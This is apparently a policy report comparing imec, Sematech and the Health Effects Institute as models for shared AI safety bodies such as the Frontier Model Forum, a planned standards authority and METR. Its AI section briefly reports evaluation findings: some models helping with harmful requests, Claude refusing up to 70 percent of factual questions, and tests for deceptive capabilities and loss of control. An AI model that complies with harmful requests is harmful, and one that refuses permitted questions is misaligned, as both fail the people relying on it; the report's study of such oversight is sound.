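In October the Department of Commerce added awards totaling up to $389 million for four companies working on power chips and their materials, according to Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026). A month later it finalized an award of up to $38 million to Diraq, a quantum computing company, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq* (2026).

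These grants may produce useful technology, and companies can start work without waiting for a new research centre. xLight's project addresses the part of EUV that caused the longest delay. But a grant to one firm does not give its rivals access to shared equipment or rights to the results. It also does little to help a small supplier that needs access to a production line.

The Commerce Department would also find it hard to act as a neutral host. In August 2025 it took 9.9 percent of Intel's shares, and the three companies that won awards by mid-July agreed to give it shares too. A chipmaker that competes with Intel might hesitate to bring its secrets to a centre run by one of Intel's large shareholders.

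### What Flanders and Natcast can be compared on

Natcast's ten-year agreement was a stronger written promise than imec's five-year grant agreements with Flanders. Imec's support lasted because successive Flemish governments kept renewing it, while the next US administration rejected Natcast's agreement about seven months after taking office. The comparison is good evidence that a long contract cannot replace continuing political support.

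Having several sources of income gives an institute some protection if a government withdraws its funding. The Commerce Department supplied virtually all of Natcast's money, so Natcast could not continue without it. The Semiconductor Research Corporation already had other partners but still lost more than two thirds of its employees when its award ended. Imec would also have to cut its research if Flanders withdrew, but contracts with companies would still bring in most of its income. A new institute cannot have this protection at the start, and imec itself began almost entirely on public grants.

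The comparison cannot prove that forty years of public money caused imec's success. MIETEC, the chip factory from the same Flemish programme, never grew into a major chipmaker. Other European research institutes have had long public support but attracted far fewer companies. Imec also had capable managers and a close relationship with ASML.

Natcast closed because of a legal dispute and a change of government, before anyone could tell whether rivals would share important research there, so its closure doesn't prove that its design was bad either. The political conditions also differed, because Flanders had no large chipmaker to compete with imec for public money, while American officials could give the NSTC's funds directly to American companies. The amount of money may have mattered too, since Natcast's agreement was worth about a hundred times the $72 million that Flanders initially invested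 in imec, before adjusting for inflation.

Van den hove told CSIS that imec had to build trust with its partners over decades. Imec started its first affiliation programme at least eight years after it was founded. If Flanders had stopped paying after two years, imec would have closed before rival companies had begun to share research there.

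## Sematech, a consortium run by its members

In the mid-1980s American chipmakers were losing customers to Japan. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, recalled in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003) that Japanese factories got two to three times as many wafers from the same machines as American factories did. In 1987 and 1988 fourteen American companies, including Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments, formed Sematech (short for semiconductor manufacturing technology), a research consortium in Austin, Texas, to improve their manufacturing. It spent about $200 million a year, and the US Defense Department paid nearly half.

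### Votes, fees and engineers

The member firms ran Sematech through a set of boards, according to CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act*. The main board set general policy and chose the chief executive. A technical board decided the broad research priorities, and smaller boards advised on particular projects. Everyone on the technical boards came from a member company. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, had a seat on the main board but no vote. The government's grants had no fixed technical targets, so the members could change the research plan each year. Toolmakers and materials suppliers formed their own association to work with Sematech, and it also had a seat on the main board, according to Flamm and Wang's *SEMATECH Revisited* (2003).

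Each member paid 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. These limits favoured large firms. A company with chip sales of $50 million paid 2 percent of them, while one with sales of $5 billion paid 0.3 percent. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, report that executives of smaller firms, such as Cypress Semiconductor, said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year or more. Even if these firms had joined, they might have had little influence on the research.

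Sematech accepted only American-owned firms. In 1988 it turned away the American arm of a Japanese chipmaker. Irwin and Klenow identify the chipmaker as Hitachi, while Flamm and Wang identify it as NEC. Members could do any research they liked outside the consortium and could leave with two years' notice. Sematech itself could not sell chips.

About 220 of Sematech's 400 technical staff were engineers on assignment from member firms for six months to two and a half years. Many were among their companies' best, because Sematech's chief executives pressed members to send such people and the members wanted full value for their dues. When these engineers went home, their standing helped persuade colleagues to use what they had learned. But some arrived with favourite projects from their own companies that had little to do with Sematech's plans. Managers also competed to control contracts, so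 Sematech created an investment council with open rules for awarding them.

At first, members had exclusive use of Sematech's research results for two years, after which other American firms could license them for a small royalty. A toolmaker that developed a machine with Sematech's help could not sell it to non-members for a year. Toolmakers objected to the lost sales, and non-members objected to the delay. Sematech suspended the ban in late 1991 and dropped the two-year exclusive licence. Members kept the right to order new machines first, which gave them a lead of six to nine months.

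### Why the members turned to their suppliers

Sematech's founders planned to improve manufacturing together on two production lines, using memory-chip technology from IBM and AT&T. Moore remembered that some members expected to get the next generation of chip technology, while others wanted joint research on how to run a factory. Sematech spent heavily on the lines but made little progress. Its managers found that they could do little to improve manufacturing without running a factory at full volume.

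Ham and colleagues give another reason, which they consider the main one. The members did not want to show one another the manufacturing processes their sales depended on. In its second year Sematech therefore began to move from joint process work to projects with toolmakers and materials suppliers. A more reliable etching machine helps every chipmaker that buys it, and none of them has to reveal how it makes its chips.

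Sematech quickly shifted money from its own production lines to projects with equipment makers. Spending on these projects rose from less than $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million by 1991, more than half its budget. Purchases of machines for its own lines fell from $119 million in 1989 to $45 million in 1990.

This change made cooperation between chipmakers easier but worried the suppliers, who feared that their secrets would reach competing suppliers. Sematech responded by moving most equipment projects to the suppliers' own sites and generally letting them own the resulting IP. Sematech also put $75 million into GCA, an American maker of lithography machines, but GCA still closed. Micron, LSI Logic and Harris, all founding members, complained that Sematech was giving money to equipment companies instead of developing processes for more advanced chips.

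Members did share some information about their factories once Sematech had made it anonymous. In blind benchmarking, they submitted about fifty measures of performance, and each company could recognise only its own figures in the results. CSIS reports that one company learned its electricity was the most expensive in the group and negotiated a lower price. Moore also valued the chance for engineers from rival firms to talk openly, which fear of antitrust law had prevented. The engineers found that they were working on much the same problems, and their companies then wasted less of their own research effort on duplication and dead ends.

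Sematech's members cooperated best on the machines they all bought and least on the chips they competed to make. For frontier AI developers, the equivalent of a shared machine might be a test or monitoring tool that they all use. Training methods would be the equivalent of process recipes, and a consortium would probably struggle to get members to share them.

### Sematech's rules beside imec's

| | Sematech | Imec |
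|---|---|---|
| Who sets the agenda | Boards of members' representatives | Imec's managers, with advice from partners and outside experts |
| What a firm joins | The whole agenda | One programme at a time, or a broad set as a core partner |
| What it pays | A share of its chip sales, within limits | An entrance fee and yearly fees for each programme |
| How new work starts | Members agree on it | Imec drafts a programme and signs separate contracts |
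| Who can use the results | All members | Each partner, as its contract allows |
| Who keeps the IP | Usually the supplier, in equipment projects | Imec has rights to most shared results |
| Who does the research | Mostly engineers on assignment from members | Mostly imec's own employees |
| When results are due | Mostly within one to three years | Three to eight years before they reach the market |

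Poster and colleagues report that about 80 percent of Sematech's research money went to short-term projects close to the market. Imec leaves most such work to private projects with one partner.

Sematech's single commitment gave it a dependable budget, and it could move $100 million a year between subjects without renegotiating with each company. But a member could not pay for only the research it wanted. Micron had to keep paying for supplier projects it opposed or leave Sematech. At imec, a partner that dislikes one programme can drop it and stay in the others.

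Equal access was simpler than imec's system, because no member had to worry that a competitor had negotiated better terms. But it worked partly because Sematech avoided the most sensitive subjects. Its members kept their best processes out of the common research, and suppliers worked on their machines at their own sites. Imec can bring more sensitive work into a shared programme because its contracts restrict who sees which results, but companies have to trust imec to enforce those restrictions.

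Members also benefited unequally, even though they had equal access. Flamm and Wang describe a study by John Horrigan of how share prices reacted to Sematech's technical announcements. Shares rose strongly at members such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, which made chips and also used them in their own computers and other systems. The announcements had little effect on the shares of members that mainly sold chips, such as Intel and AMD. Some non-members seemed to gain a little.

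The claim that consortia decide slowly comes largely from imec's side. Leten and colleagues make this claim but did not time decisions at either organisation. Moore's account partly supports them. He said the government extended its funding beyond the planned five years because the industry had started slowly while it looked for the best approach. He also blamed the lack of a full-time leader at the beginning, a problem any new organisation can have.

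William Spencer, Sematech's chief executive from 1990 to 1997, saw its decision-making differently. In an article that CSIS quotes, he and Peter Grindley wrote that central management had given Sematech "the autonomy and flexibility" to change its research when necessary. Spencer had his own reasons to defend Sematech, but its members did change direction in the second year and had moved most of the budget by 1991. By comparison, Imec spent three years on its own experiments before it opened the 3D chip programme to partners.

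Peña, Slusarczuk and colleagues (2021) give a less partial view in *Lessons Learned from Public-Private Partnerships (PPPs)*, a study for DARPA. They interviewed 54 experts and examined eight partnerships in detail, including imec and Sematech. They concluded that voting by members can build trust but may take longer, and that strong executive leadership is better for risky research that may have to change direction quickly. This agrees with imec's general argument. The evidence on Sematech itself suggests that its members were slow to agree on a first plan, but not that they were slow to replace it.

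### What Sematech did for its members

American firms' share of the world chip market rose from 43 percent in 1988 to 48 percent in 1994, while Japan's fell from 46 to 36 percent. CSIS gives Sematech much of the credit. But Irwin and Klenow point out that the dollar had also fallen, a trade agreement had limited Japanese competition, and the market had moved from memory chips towards microprocessors, which Intel made. These changes may explain most of the recovery.

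They studied the narrower question of whether Sematech changed how much its members spent on research. They considered two possible effects. Companies often spend too little on research that also helps their rivals, so a consortium might commit them to spend more. Sharing results might instead let them spend less, because they would not each have to pay for the same research.

Their model of sharing is

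*E* = *I* + (1 + *g*)*θS*.

Here *E* is the useful research available to a member, *I* is what it spends on its own research, *S* is the total of all members' fees, and *g* is what the government adds for each dollar of fees. The value to one member of a dollar of Sematech's research, compared with a dollar of its own, is *θ*. Suppose fourteen equal members each pay 1 percent of sales and the government matches their fees, so *g* = 1. Each member then receives research worth 28*θ* percent of its sales and can cut its own research by that amount. If it does, its total research spending, including the fee, falls by (28*θ* − 1) percent of sales.

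Irwin and Klenow tested this with 689 yearly observations from the accounts of 71 firms between 1970 and 1993. The sample included only six of Sematech's fourteen members because it left out companies such as IBM, whose main business was not chips. They compared members with non-members, allowing for each firm's age, its usual level of research spending and changes that affected the whole industry. Membership appeared to reduce research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percent of sales. Taking 1.4 percent as typical, they estimated that members saved about $300 million a year, or 9 percent of the industry's research spending. They concluded that Sematech had mainly helped firms to share research.

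In the model, a saving of 1.4 percent implies a *θ* of about 0.09, which means that a dollar of Sematech's research was worth nine cents to each member but about $1.20 to all fourteen together. Without the government's money, the same *θ* gives a saving of 0.2 percent of sales, so if the model is right, most of the saving came from the subsidy.

The estimate is weak. Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the results. They found that Irwin and Klenow had swapped the published figures for research as a share of sales and research as a share of assets. One estimate, published as a fall of 1.04 percentage points, was almost zero when they ran it again. Another, which gave more weight to large firms, still showed a fall of 1.53 points. The comparison group was also poor, since only 11 of the 71 firms made a broad range of chips as Sematech's members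 did, and 12 were not directly involved in making chips.

Flamm and Wang then added 46 firms and five more years of data. They still found signs that members had spent somewhat less on research, but the margins of error were very large. They also showed why lower spending cannot establish what effect Sematech had. Suppose two companies must each spend $60 million on preliminary research before a $40 million project that will earn $90 million. Neither will start alone, because the total cost is $100 million. If they share the preliminary research, each pays $70 million and both go ahead. Sharing increases research spending in this hypothetical case, although Irwin and Klenow's model predicts a fall.

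Link and Finan observe in *Quantifying the private returns to collaborative research* that studies of the financial return to members are rare. Flamm and Wang describe one by Link, Teece and Finan, who asked members what they had gained from a sample of projects completed by April 1993. The companies had never recorded these gains consistently, so some of their answers may have been little more than guesses. The researchers counted a benefit as zero if a company would not put a number on it, so they thought their estimate of the return was probably too low.

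Other figures come from Sematech and its members. Intel paid about $17 million a year and believed that it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better production. One of Sematech's strategists claimed that members earned 540 percent a year on their investment, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *SEMATECH’s collaborative model*. CSIS says members had reported a return of 20 to 1 by the early 2000s, more than three times as much. Neither account explains how the return was calculated. Early results were more mixed. GAO's *Federal Research* (1991) found that two projects at major American suppliers were behind schedule, although most members' executives told GAO that they were satisfied.

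The members' own decisions are better evidence. Three left in 1992 and 1993, but the others kept paying after federal funding ended in 1996, and paid more than before. Flamm and Wang consider this the one certain sign that many members found Sematech worth the money.

These studies compare members with non-members, or benefits with fees. None compares Sematech with a neutral institute doing similar research, so they do not show that a consortium was the best way to organise the work. Chipmakers might have saved as much by sharing research at a place like imec. Grindley, Mowery and Silverman's *SEMATECH and Collaborative Research* (1994), a case study of how to design such a consortium, comes closer to addressing that question. Flamm and Wang recommend it as a history but do not include it among the three studies that measured Sematech's effects with any rigour.

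### The case for member control

Companies may commit more to research they have helped choose. Peña and colleagues found that industry members placed less value on a partnership's results when they had no part in selecting the projects. Sematech's experience fits this finding, since its members sent good engineers, who then promoted the results within their own companies. Moore said the industry had never before committed such good people to a partnership with government. But member control may not have been the only reason for this commitment. Clark McFadden, a lawyer who introduced Moore's talk, doubted that Sematech would have formed without the government, whose involvement made most companies feel they had to join.

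Members can also bind themselves to common standards. Sematech had engineers from member firms write specifications for factory software so that programs from different suppliers could work together, and then trained the suppliers to use them. The later 300 mm consortia did the same for wafer carriers, and suppliers had to comply because the members made most of the world's chips. Imec can develop and recommend a standard, but it cannot promise what its partners will buy. Safety tests for AI would raise the same problem, because an institute could write the tests but only the developers could commit to running them before each release.

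The third advantage of a member-run consortium is that no outside body gains power over the firms. Imec chooses its own research, keeps rights to most of the results and employs people who can see several partners' confidential data. A partner that objects can complain or leave, but it cannot replace the managers. Sematech's members could replace its managers and redirect its research. Most of the knowledge went back to the members and their suppliers. This left Sematech weaker, because much of its expertise lay with engineers who would soon return to their employers. The research centre at Albany eventually absorbed Sematech.

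Member control benefits companies outside the consortium less. Sematech's members set fees that were hardest on small firms, and for several years they delayed their competitors' access to new machines. Moore listed Sematech's failure to attract more American members among its disappointments. The number of American chip companies grew rapidly during Sematech's lifetime, but almost none of the new ones joined.

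## The Health Effects Institute, where results can hurt the funders

Unlike chipmakers at imec, vehicle makers that fund research on exhaust fumes can be hurt by accurate results, because evidence of harm can lead to stricter rules and higher costs. The Health Effects Institute (HEI) in Boston has funded such research since 1980. Half of its core money comes from vehicle makers and half from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates them.

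### Why a regulator and an industry set it up together

In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to make vehicle companies test the health effects of their emissions. EPA and the companies were on poor terms. In *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (2022), Daniel Greenbaum, then HEI's president, described what they produced as "dueling, defensive science" that did not advance understanding. EPA's administrator and the companies' chief executives discussed an alternative in 1978 and 1979, and launched HEI in 1980. Its first chairman, Archibald Cox, had been the Watergate special prosecutor.

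Twenty-four car and engine makers funded HEI in 1986, according to GAO's *Air Quality Standards*. In 2025, 19 did, including Ford, General Motors, Toyota and Volkswagen. A new emissions limit affects all of these competitors, but not equally. A company that makes mainly diesel engines, for example, has more to lose from research on diesel exhaust.

HEI seldom does research itself. It commissions studies, mostly from university scientists, and has funded more than 390, according to *About HEI*.

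### How a study reaches publication

EPA's administrator and the main industry sponsors must both approve HEI's directors, who cannot be affiliated with any sponsor. Either side can therefore reject a candidate who seems to favour the other. The board appoints two committees of scientists, one for research and one for review, without asking the sponsors. Nobody who works for a sponsor may sit on either committee.

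Sponsors have the most influence at the start. HEI writes a research plan every five years after consulting them, along with scientists, environmental groups and other officials. Sponsors can suggest questions and comment on a draft call for proposals, but the research committee sets the final priorities, according to the Health Effects Institute's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025). Sponsors may not apply for the research money or help decide who gets it. Outside experts score the proposals, the research committee chooses among them, and the board approves the choice.

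The research committee at the Health Effects Institute (HEI) supervises each study, and outside auditors also inspect those that involve human subjects or that regulators are likely to use. Once the scientists submit their final report, the review committee takes over from the research committee. *HEI's Research and Review Processes* explains that the review committee has no part in choosing or supervising studies, so the people who backed a project do not judge whether it succeeded. The reviewers can ask for changes and write a commentary on the study's strengths and weaknesses. HEI publishes the report and commentary together, free of charge, whatever the study found.

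Scientists have to report every analysis they performed, which makes it harder to leave out those with unwelcome results. They may also publish in journals without HEI's approval, before or after its review. A funder that wanted to suppress a result would therefore have to stop both HEI and the scientists from publishing it.

Funders see some work early. Scientists present their progress at the Health Effects Institute's annual conference, which sponsors attend. The institute's *Conflict of Interest Policies* also allows a sponsor's employee with the right expertise to join a laboratory visit. People associated with sponsors may review drafts of special reports, which usually survey existing research, but they have no role in reviewing the results of individual studies. The policy has no rule on whether sponsors may receive a finished report shortly before the public does. With an early copy,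 a company could prepare its response but could not change the text.

HEI does not take positions on policy. Greenbaum explained that the board feared people would read any later result as support for a position HEI had already taken. HEI has not always kept strictly to this rule. In 1991, a panel it convened on asbestos recommended strong steps to limit exposure. When a regulator or a company quotes only the convenient part of a study, HEI writes to correct it.

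### The Six Cities reanalysis

In its best-known work, HEI checked two studies it had not commissioned. The Harvard Six Cities Study, published in 1993, followed 8,111 people in six American cities. A 1995 study used records on a much larger group that the American Cancer Society had enrolled in 1982. Both studies linked early death to fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across and come largely from burning fuel.

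The original studies reported relative risks of 1.26 and 1.17 (Arnett 2010, *The EPA's Fine Particulate Matter PM2.5 Standards, Lung Disease, and Mortality*). These figures compare death rates in the most and least polluted places, after allowing for differences such as smoking. A relative risk of 1.26 means that for every 100 deaths in the cleanest city, a similar group of people in the dirtiest would have 126.

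EPA relied heavily on these studies when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997. The agency estimated that partly meeting them would cost $6.3 billion a year and bring $69 billion to $144 billion in benefits. Arnett, who wrote for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, put the cost at $70 billion or more and saw no benefit to public health.

Companies that burned fossil fuels would pay much of this cost, and they could not check the evidence. The Harvard scientists kept their participants' health records confidential, so opponents accused EPA of relying on "secret science", according to Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates*. The companies had a financial motive, but their complaint was reasonable because very expensive rules depended on data that only the original scientists had examined. The scientists also had good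 reason not to publish thousands of people's medical histories.

EPA, Congress and industry all asked HEI to examine the data independently. HEI gave the job to an outside team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The original scientists let this team see all their data, and the team kept the participants' identities private.

Krewski's team first checked the quality of the data and then repeated the original calculations. It also tested whether the result depended on the choice of statistical model. Studies of this kind typically use a model of the form

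*h* = *h*₀ × e^(*βx* + *γz*).

Here *h* is a person's risk of dying at a given time, *h*₀ is the risk for a comparison group, *x* is the pollution where the person lives, and *z* stands for everything else the scientists measured, such as smoking. The size of *β* shows how strongly pollution is linked to death. If polluted cities have another problem that *z* leaves out, *β* may wrongly include that problem's effects along with those of fine particles. The team therefore tried other models and tested extensively whether polluting gases could explain the deaths.

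HEI published the results in 2000. The data were sound, the team reproduced the original results, and the link between fine particles and deaths held up under the alternative methods. *Extended Follow-Up and Spatial Analysis of the American Cancer Society Study* (Krewski, Jerrett and colleagues, 2009) covered 18 years of follow-up on the same people, compared with seven in the original study. For every additional 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air, the risk of death was 3 to 15 percent higher, depending on the cause. For heart disease caused by a reduced blood supply, the increase was 24 percent in a more detailed model. In the later Six Cities follow-up, *Chronic Exposure to Fine Particles and Mortality* (Lepeule, 2012), mortality was 14 percent higher for the same increase in pollution. These figures are not directly comparable with the original 1.26 and 1.17, which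 covered the full difference in pollution between the dirtiest and cleanest places.

The 2009 study provides weaker independent confirmation than the reanalysis, because Arden Pope, who led the original American Cancer Society study, co-wrote it. But HEI's review committee wanted analyses that included two pollutants at once, and it thought that combining deaths from heart and lung disease made the results harder to interpret. HEI also published the study's finding that the estimated risks were mostly much larger in Los Angeles than in New York.

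The companies had asked for the reanalysis before they knew the answer, which made the result harder for them to dismiss. The reanalysis also replaced an argument about whether to release the data with a check that both sides could accept. However, the results came three years after EPA had set its limits, too late to help EPA write the rule, though they could still support or undermine it.

### Results about the funders' own products

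Power stations and other sources also produce fine particles, so the Six Cities dispute concerned other industries as well as vehicle makers. Other HEI work has been more directly about vehicle makers' products. In 2010 an HEI review found strong evidence that traffic pollution makes children's asthma worse. A study HEI published in 2025 found that national limits on exhaust emissions had probably reduced harm to newborn babies, while short-term local measures against congestion had done little.

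Sponsors have asked for research that turned out badly for them. At their urging, HEI chose three teams to study people exposed to low levels of fine particles: 68 million in the United States, 8 million in Canada and 25 million in Europe. According to Greenbaum's summary in the National Academies' *Protection of Research Integrity* (2023), a record of a workshop on sponsors' influence, all three teams found links between exposure and poor health, and regulators on both continents were using the results to decide on new limits. The size of the effect varied between and within the studies.

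Some results have been more welcome to industry. In a study funded by HEI, nearly 90 older adults breathed controlled amounts of ozone. The scientists found few effects on the heart and blood vessels, although ozone did affect the lungs.

HEI has also corrected its own work. In 2002, scientists at Johns Hopkins University and Health Canada found problems with a statistical model used in most studies of daily pollution and deaths, including HEI's study of 90 American cities. HEI published revised analyses of that study and of others the EPA had selected.

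### Critics on both sides

The reanalysis did not persuade everyone who opposed the limits. The epidemiologist Enstrom (2012) complained that Harvard and the American Cancer Society still kept the data from other scientists. This is a real limit of HEI's approach, because outsiders could read the team's methods and results but could not repeat the work, so they had to trust the team.

James Enstrom later analysed the original American Cancer Society questionnaires and concluded in *Fine Particulate Matter and Total Mortality in Cancer Prevention Study Cohort Reanalysis* that fine particles do not cause premature deaths. Pope, Krewski and colleagues replied in *Fine Particulate Air Pollution and Mortality* that the HEI reanalysis and several longer studies of the same group had consistently found a link between fine particles and mortality. They were defending their own work, but similar findings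 in the Six Cities data and in HEI's three later studies support their reply.

Other critics questioned the statistics. According to Lepeule, Suresh Moolgavkar argued that the effect of pollution might not rise in a straight line and that there were too few observations at low levels. HEI's studies of low exposure later supplied far more of those observations.

At the National Academies workshop, Gary Ruskin of the campaign group U.S. Right to Know called a partnership like HEI a "nonstarter" for the food and chemical industries. He said internal documents showed that Coca-Cola and other food companies had used such partnerships to control public debate and avoid regulation. Nicholas Chartres, of the University of California, San Francisco, added that disclosing a conflict of interest does not protect scientists from it.

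Greenbaum replied that public money for environmental health research had fallen, and that HEI offered a way to use private money without the worst effects of industry influence. Ruskin's evidence came from other industries, and he gave no example of HEI changing or hiding a result. Lisa Bero, an editor for Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, thought openness was not enough and wanted independent people to control research from beginning to end. HEI meets most of that demand once it has chosen a question, but its funders help choose the questions and the directors, and they decide every five years whether to continue funding it. They could use this power to steer HEI away from a subject without changing a report, and outsiders would find this hard to detect.

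### Funding in 2025 and 2026

EPA's support for HEI's main air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in the year to June 2025, according to the Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2018) reports an earlier grant of $25 million for 2015 to 2020, or about $5 million a year. As support for the main programme fell, EPA's payments to HEI for energy research, mostly on oil and gas, rose from $2.4 million to $5.1 million, so its total payments rose slightly, to $7.4 million. Industry contributed about $5.3 million in both years.

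Government and industry may no longer fund the main programme in roughly equal shares. If all the industry money went to that programme, EPA's share fell from 45 to 30 percent. Its actual share was probably higher than 30 percent, because the industry figure may include oil companies' payments for energy research, and the timing of payments can affect a single year's accounts.

HEI spent $2.5 million more than it received that year. The shortfall is less alarming than it looks because HEI covered it with money that donors had already given for particular purposes. HEI's unrestricted reserves grew slightly, but at $2.1 million they would cover only about seven weeks of spending.

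EPA cancelled many university research grants partway through in spring 2025, as E&E News' *EPA research cuts stoke fears over scientific independence* reported. EPA was still sponsoring the Health Effects Institute (HEI) at the end of 2025, but HEI's annual report does not mention a new five-year grant. Congress gave EPA $8.82 billion in January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency FY2026 Appropriations* (2026), but that does not guarantee funding for HEI. HEI planned to start new studies in 2026 and is looking for more sponsors.

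Joint funding protects HEI best when its two main funders want different things. A regulator that wants strict limits can object if companies try to weaken the research, and companies can object if the regulator exaggerates the danger. If a government wants to remove limits, both funders may prefer to hear that pollution does little harm. HEI's committees would then have to provide the protection that balanced funding normally gives.

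### How HEI differs from imec

Unlike imec, HEI sells no private or privileged access to results. A vehicle maker that pays nothing can read the same reports as General Motors. Companies contribute partly because American law made them responsible for testing their emissions. They also get some say in which questions HEI studies, and evidence that EPA is likely to accept. EPA cited 38 HEI reports in its most recent scientific assessments of four types of pollutant. If no regulator had used the results, companies might have had little reason to keep paying.

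Imec keeps commercial secrets, while HEI mainly protects the privacy of the people whose health records its scientists use. AI developers also have commercial secrets, and they sometimes redact what outside evaluators publish about their models. The Six Cities reanalysis suggests another arrangement, in which an outside team sees everything and publishes its methods and conclusions but not the confidential data. For this to work, a developer would have to agree to publication before it knew the result.

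HEI has an income of $13 million and is much cheaper to run than imec, because it has no production line and pays for work in other people's laboratories. But its careful reviews take time. HEI invited proposals for research on COVID-19 and air pollution in May 2020, two months after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. It published one of the resulting studies, on the effects of lockdowns, in March 2025 and was still reviewing another at the end of that year.

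## The bodies that rival AI developers share in 2026

Frontier developers already share several organisations for work on safety. The companies run one of them, the Frontier Model Forum, and three of its members are planning another. Three organisations outside the industry test its models by agreement: METR, an American nonprofit, and two government institutes, one British and one American.

### The Frontier Model Forum

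Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its members fund it and contribute expertise, so it is the nearest thing in AI to Sematech, though it has no laboratory. The Forum's three stated tasks are to identify best practices and support standards, to advance research, and to help companies, governments, universities and civil society share information.

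Much of the Forum's output consists of reports. One describes how companies are starting to test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or attack computer systems. The Forum calls it a snapshot because the methods are changing quickly. Such a report could save a new developer some work, but it does not commit any company to running a common test.

The Forum also supports outside researchers through the AI Safety Fund, which its founders and several philanthropic donors announced in October 2023 with more than $10 million. The Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, ran the fund until the institute closed in 2025, when the Forum took over. The initial sum was less than the Health Effects Institute's income for a single year.

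In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about risks. The agreement covers flaws in models and their safeguards, threats such as attempts to break in, and new capabilities that could cause serious harm. This is the most practical kind of sharing the Forum has arranged, because a developer that learns how someone got round a rival's safeguards can check its own. The members do not publish what they exchange, so outsiders cannot judge how well the agreement works. Sematech let its members compare their factories anonymously, but anonymity would be harder for half a dozen companies whose models behave in recognisably different ways.

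### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American body to test the most powerful AI models, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit models up to thirty days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States.

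Within days the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, on which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worked. That version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then decided to create a body without the government. Reports from late September give it four functions:

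- setting standards for testing models before release
- writing rules for reporting safety incidents
- turning the companies' voluntary safety promises into specific standards
- deciding who is qualified to audit models and companies

The companies had not decided whether the authority would also test models itself, as the US government's institute does now, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Either way, they plan a body that sets standards rather than one that does research, so other organisations would have to invent the tests it required.

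FINRA gets much of its power from the state. American law requires brokers who deal with the public to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it. FINRA can fine or expel a firm. Without legal backing, the new authority could bind only the companies that accepted its rules, and its founders have not said how it would enforce them.

Competitors have objected to the plan. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the largest American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but asked who would write them and whose interests they would protect. His concern is reasonable, because a long review or an expensive audit would burden a small company more, and rules based on the largest companies' methods might not suit other developers. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly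 advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

Others doubt that the industry can police itself. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid agencies to rate their securities, an arrangement that damaged public trust during the 2008 financial crisis.

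Hassabis argued that industry would have to provide most of the money because the body would need world-class specialists and enough computing power for large-scale tests, The Straits Times reported. FINRA deals with the conflict of interest by giving public representatives a majority on its board. The Council on Foreign Relations piece warns that these representatives can develop their own conflicts. It would let companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for writing safety standards.

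The companies can also answer the charge that they want to replace the law. They first sought a body with federal oversight, and at the UN Security Council in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for national and international standards. Even so, politicians who do not want to regulate AI could cite a working industry body as a reason not to.

The authority did not yet have a chief executive in late September. 金融界 reported that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI until June 2026. They still hoped to open it by early 2027.

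### An exchange of tests in 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic have also worked together without any institution. In June and July 2025, each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models. Both relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, and they published their findings in August.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests. But OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better. OpenAI found that Claude was good at following its developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. In tests of factual accuracy, Claude refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions, so it made fewer mistakes but was less useful.

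The exchange was quick and cost little, and each company learned from tests it had not designed. Each also had a reason to be fair, since its rival was about to publish too. But a company's tests may suit the models it built them for, and no neutral party checked the comparison. Neither company had to repeat the exercise or act on the results.

Access also depended on the two companies' commercial relations. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests, but it could have ended that access too.

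### METR and its terms of access

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, became an independent nonprofit in 2023. It studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. Foundations and individuals provide most of its funding. The UK's AI Security Institute also supports it, and the European Union's AI Office pays it for technical advice.

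AI companies do give METR something of value by letting it use their models on a large scale without charge. They also control what it sees. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, companies decide whether to give outside evaluators access, and they grant it under a non-disclosure agreement for one release at a time. A company that disliked METR's conclusions could decline to work with it on its next model.

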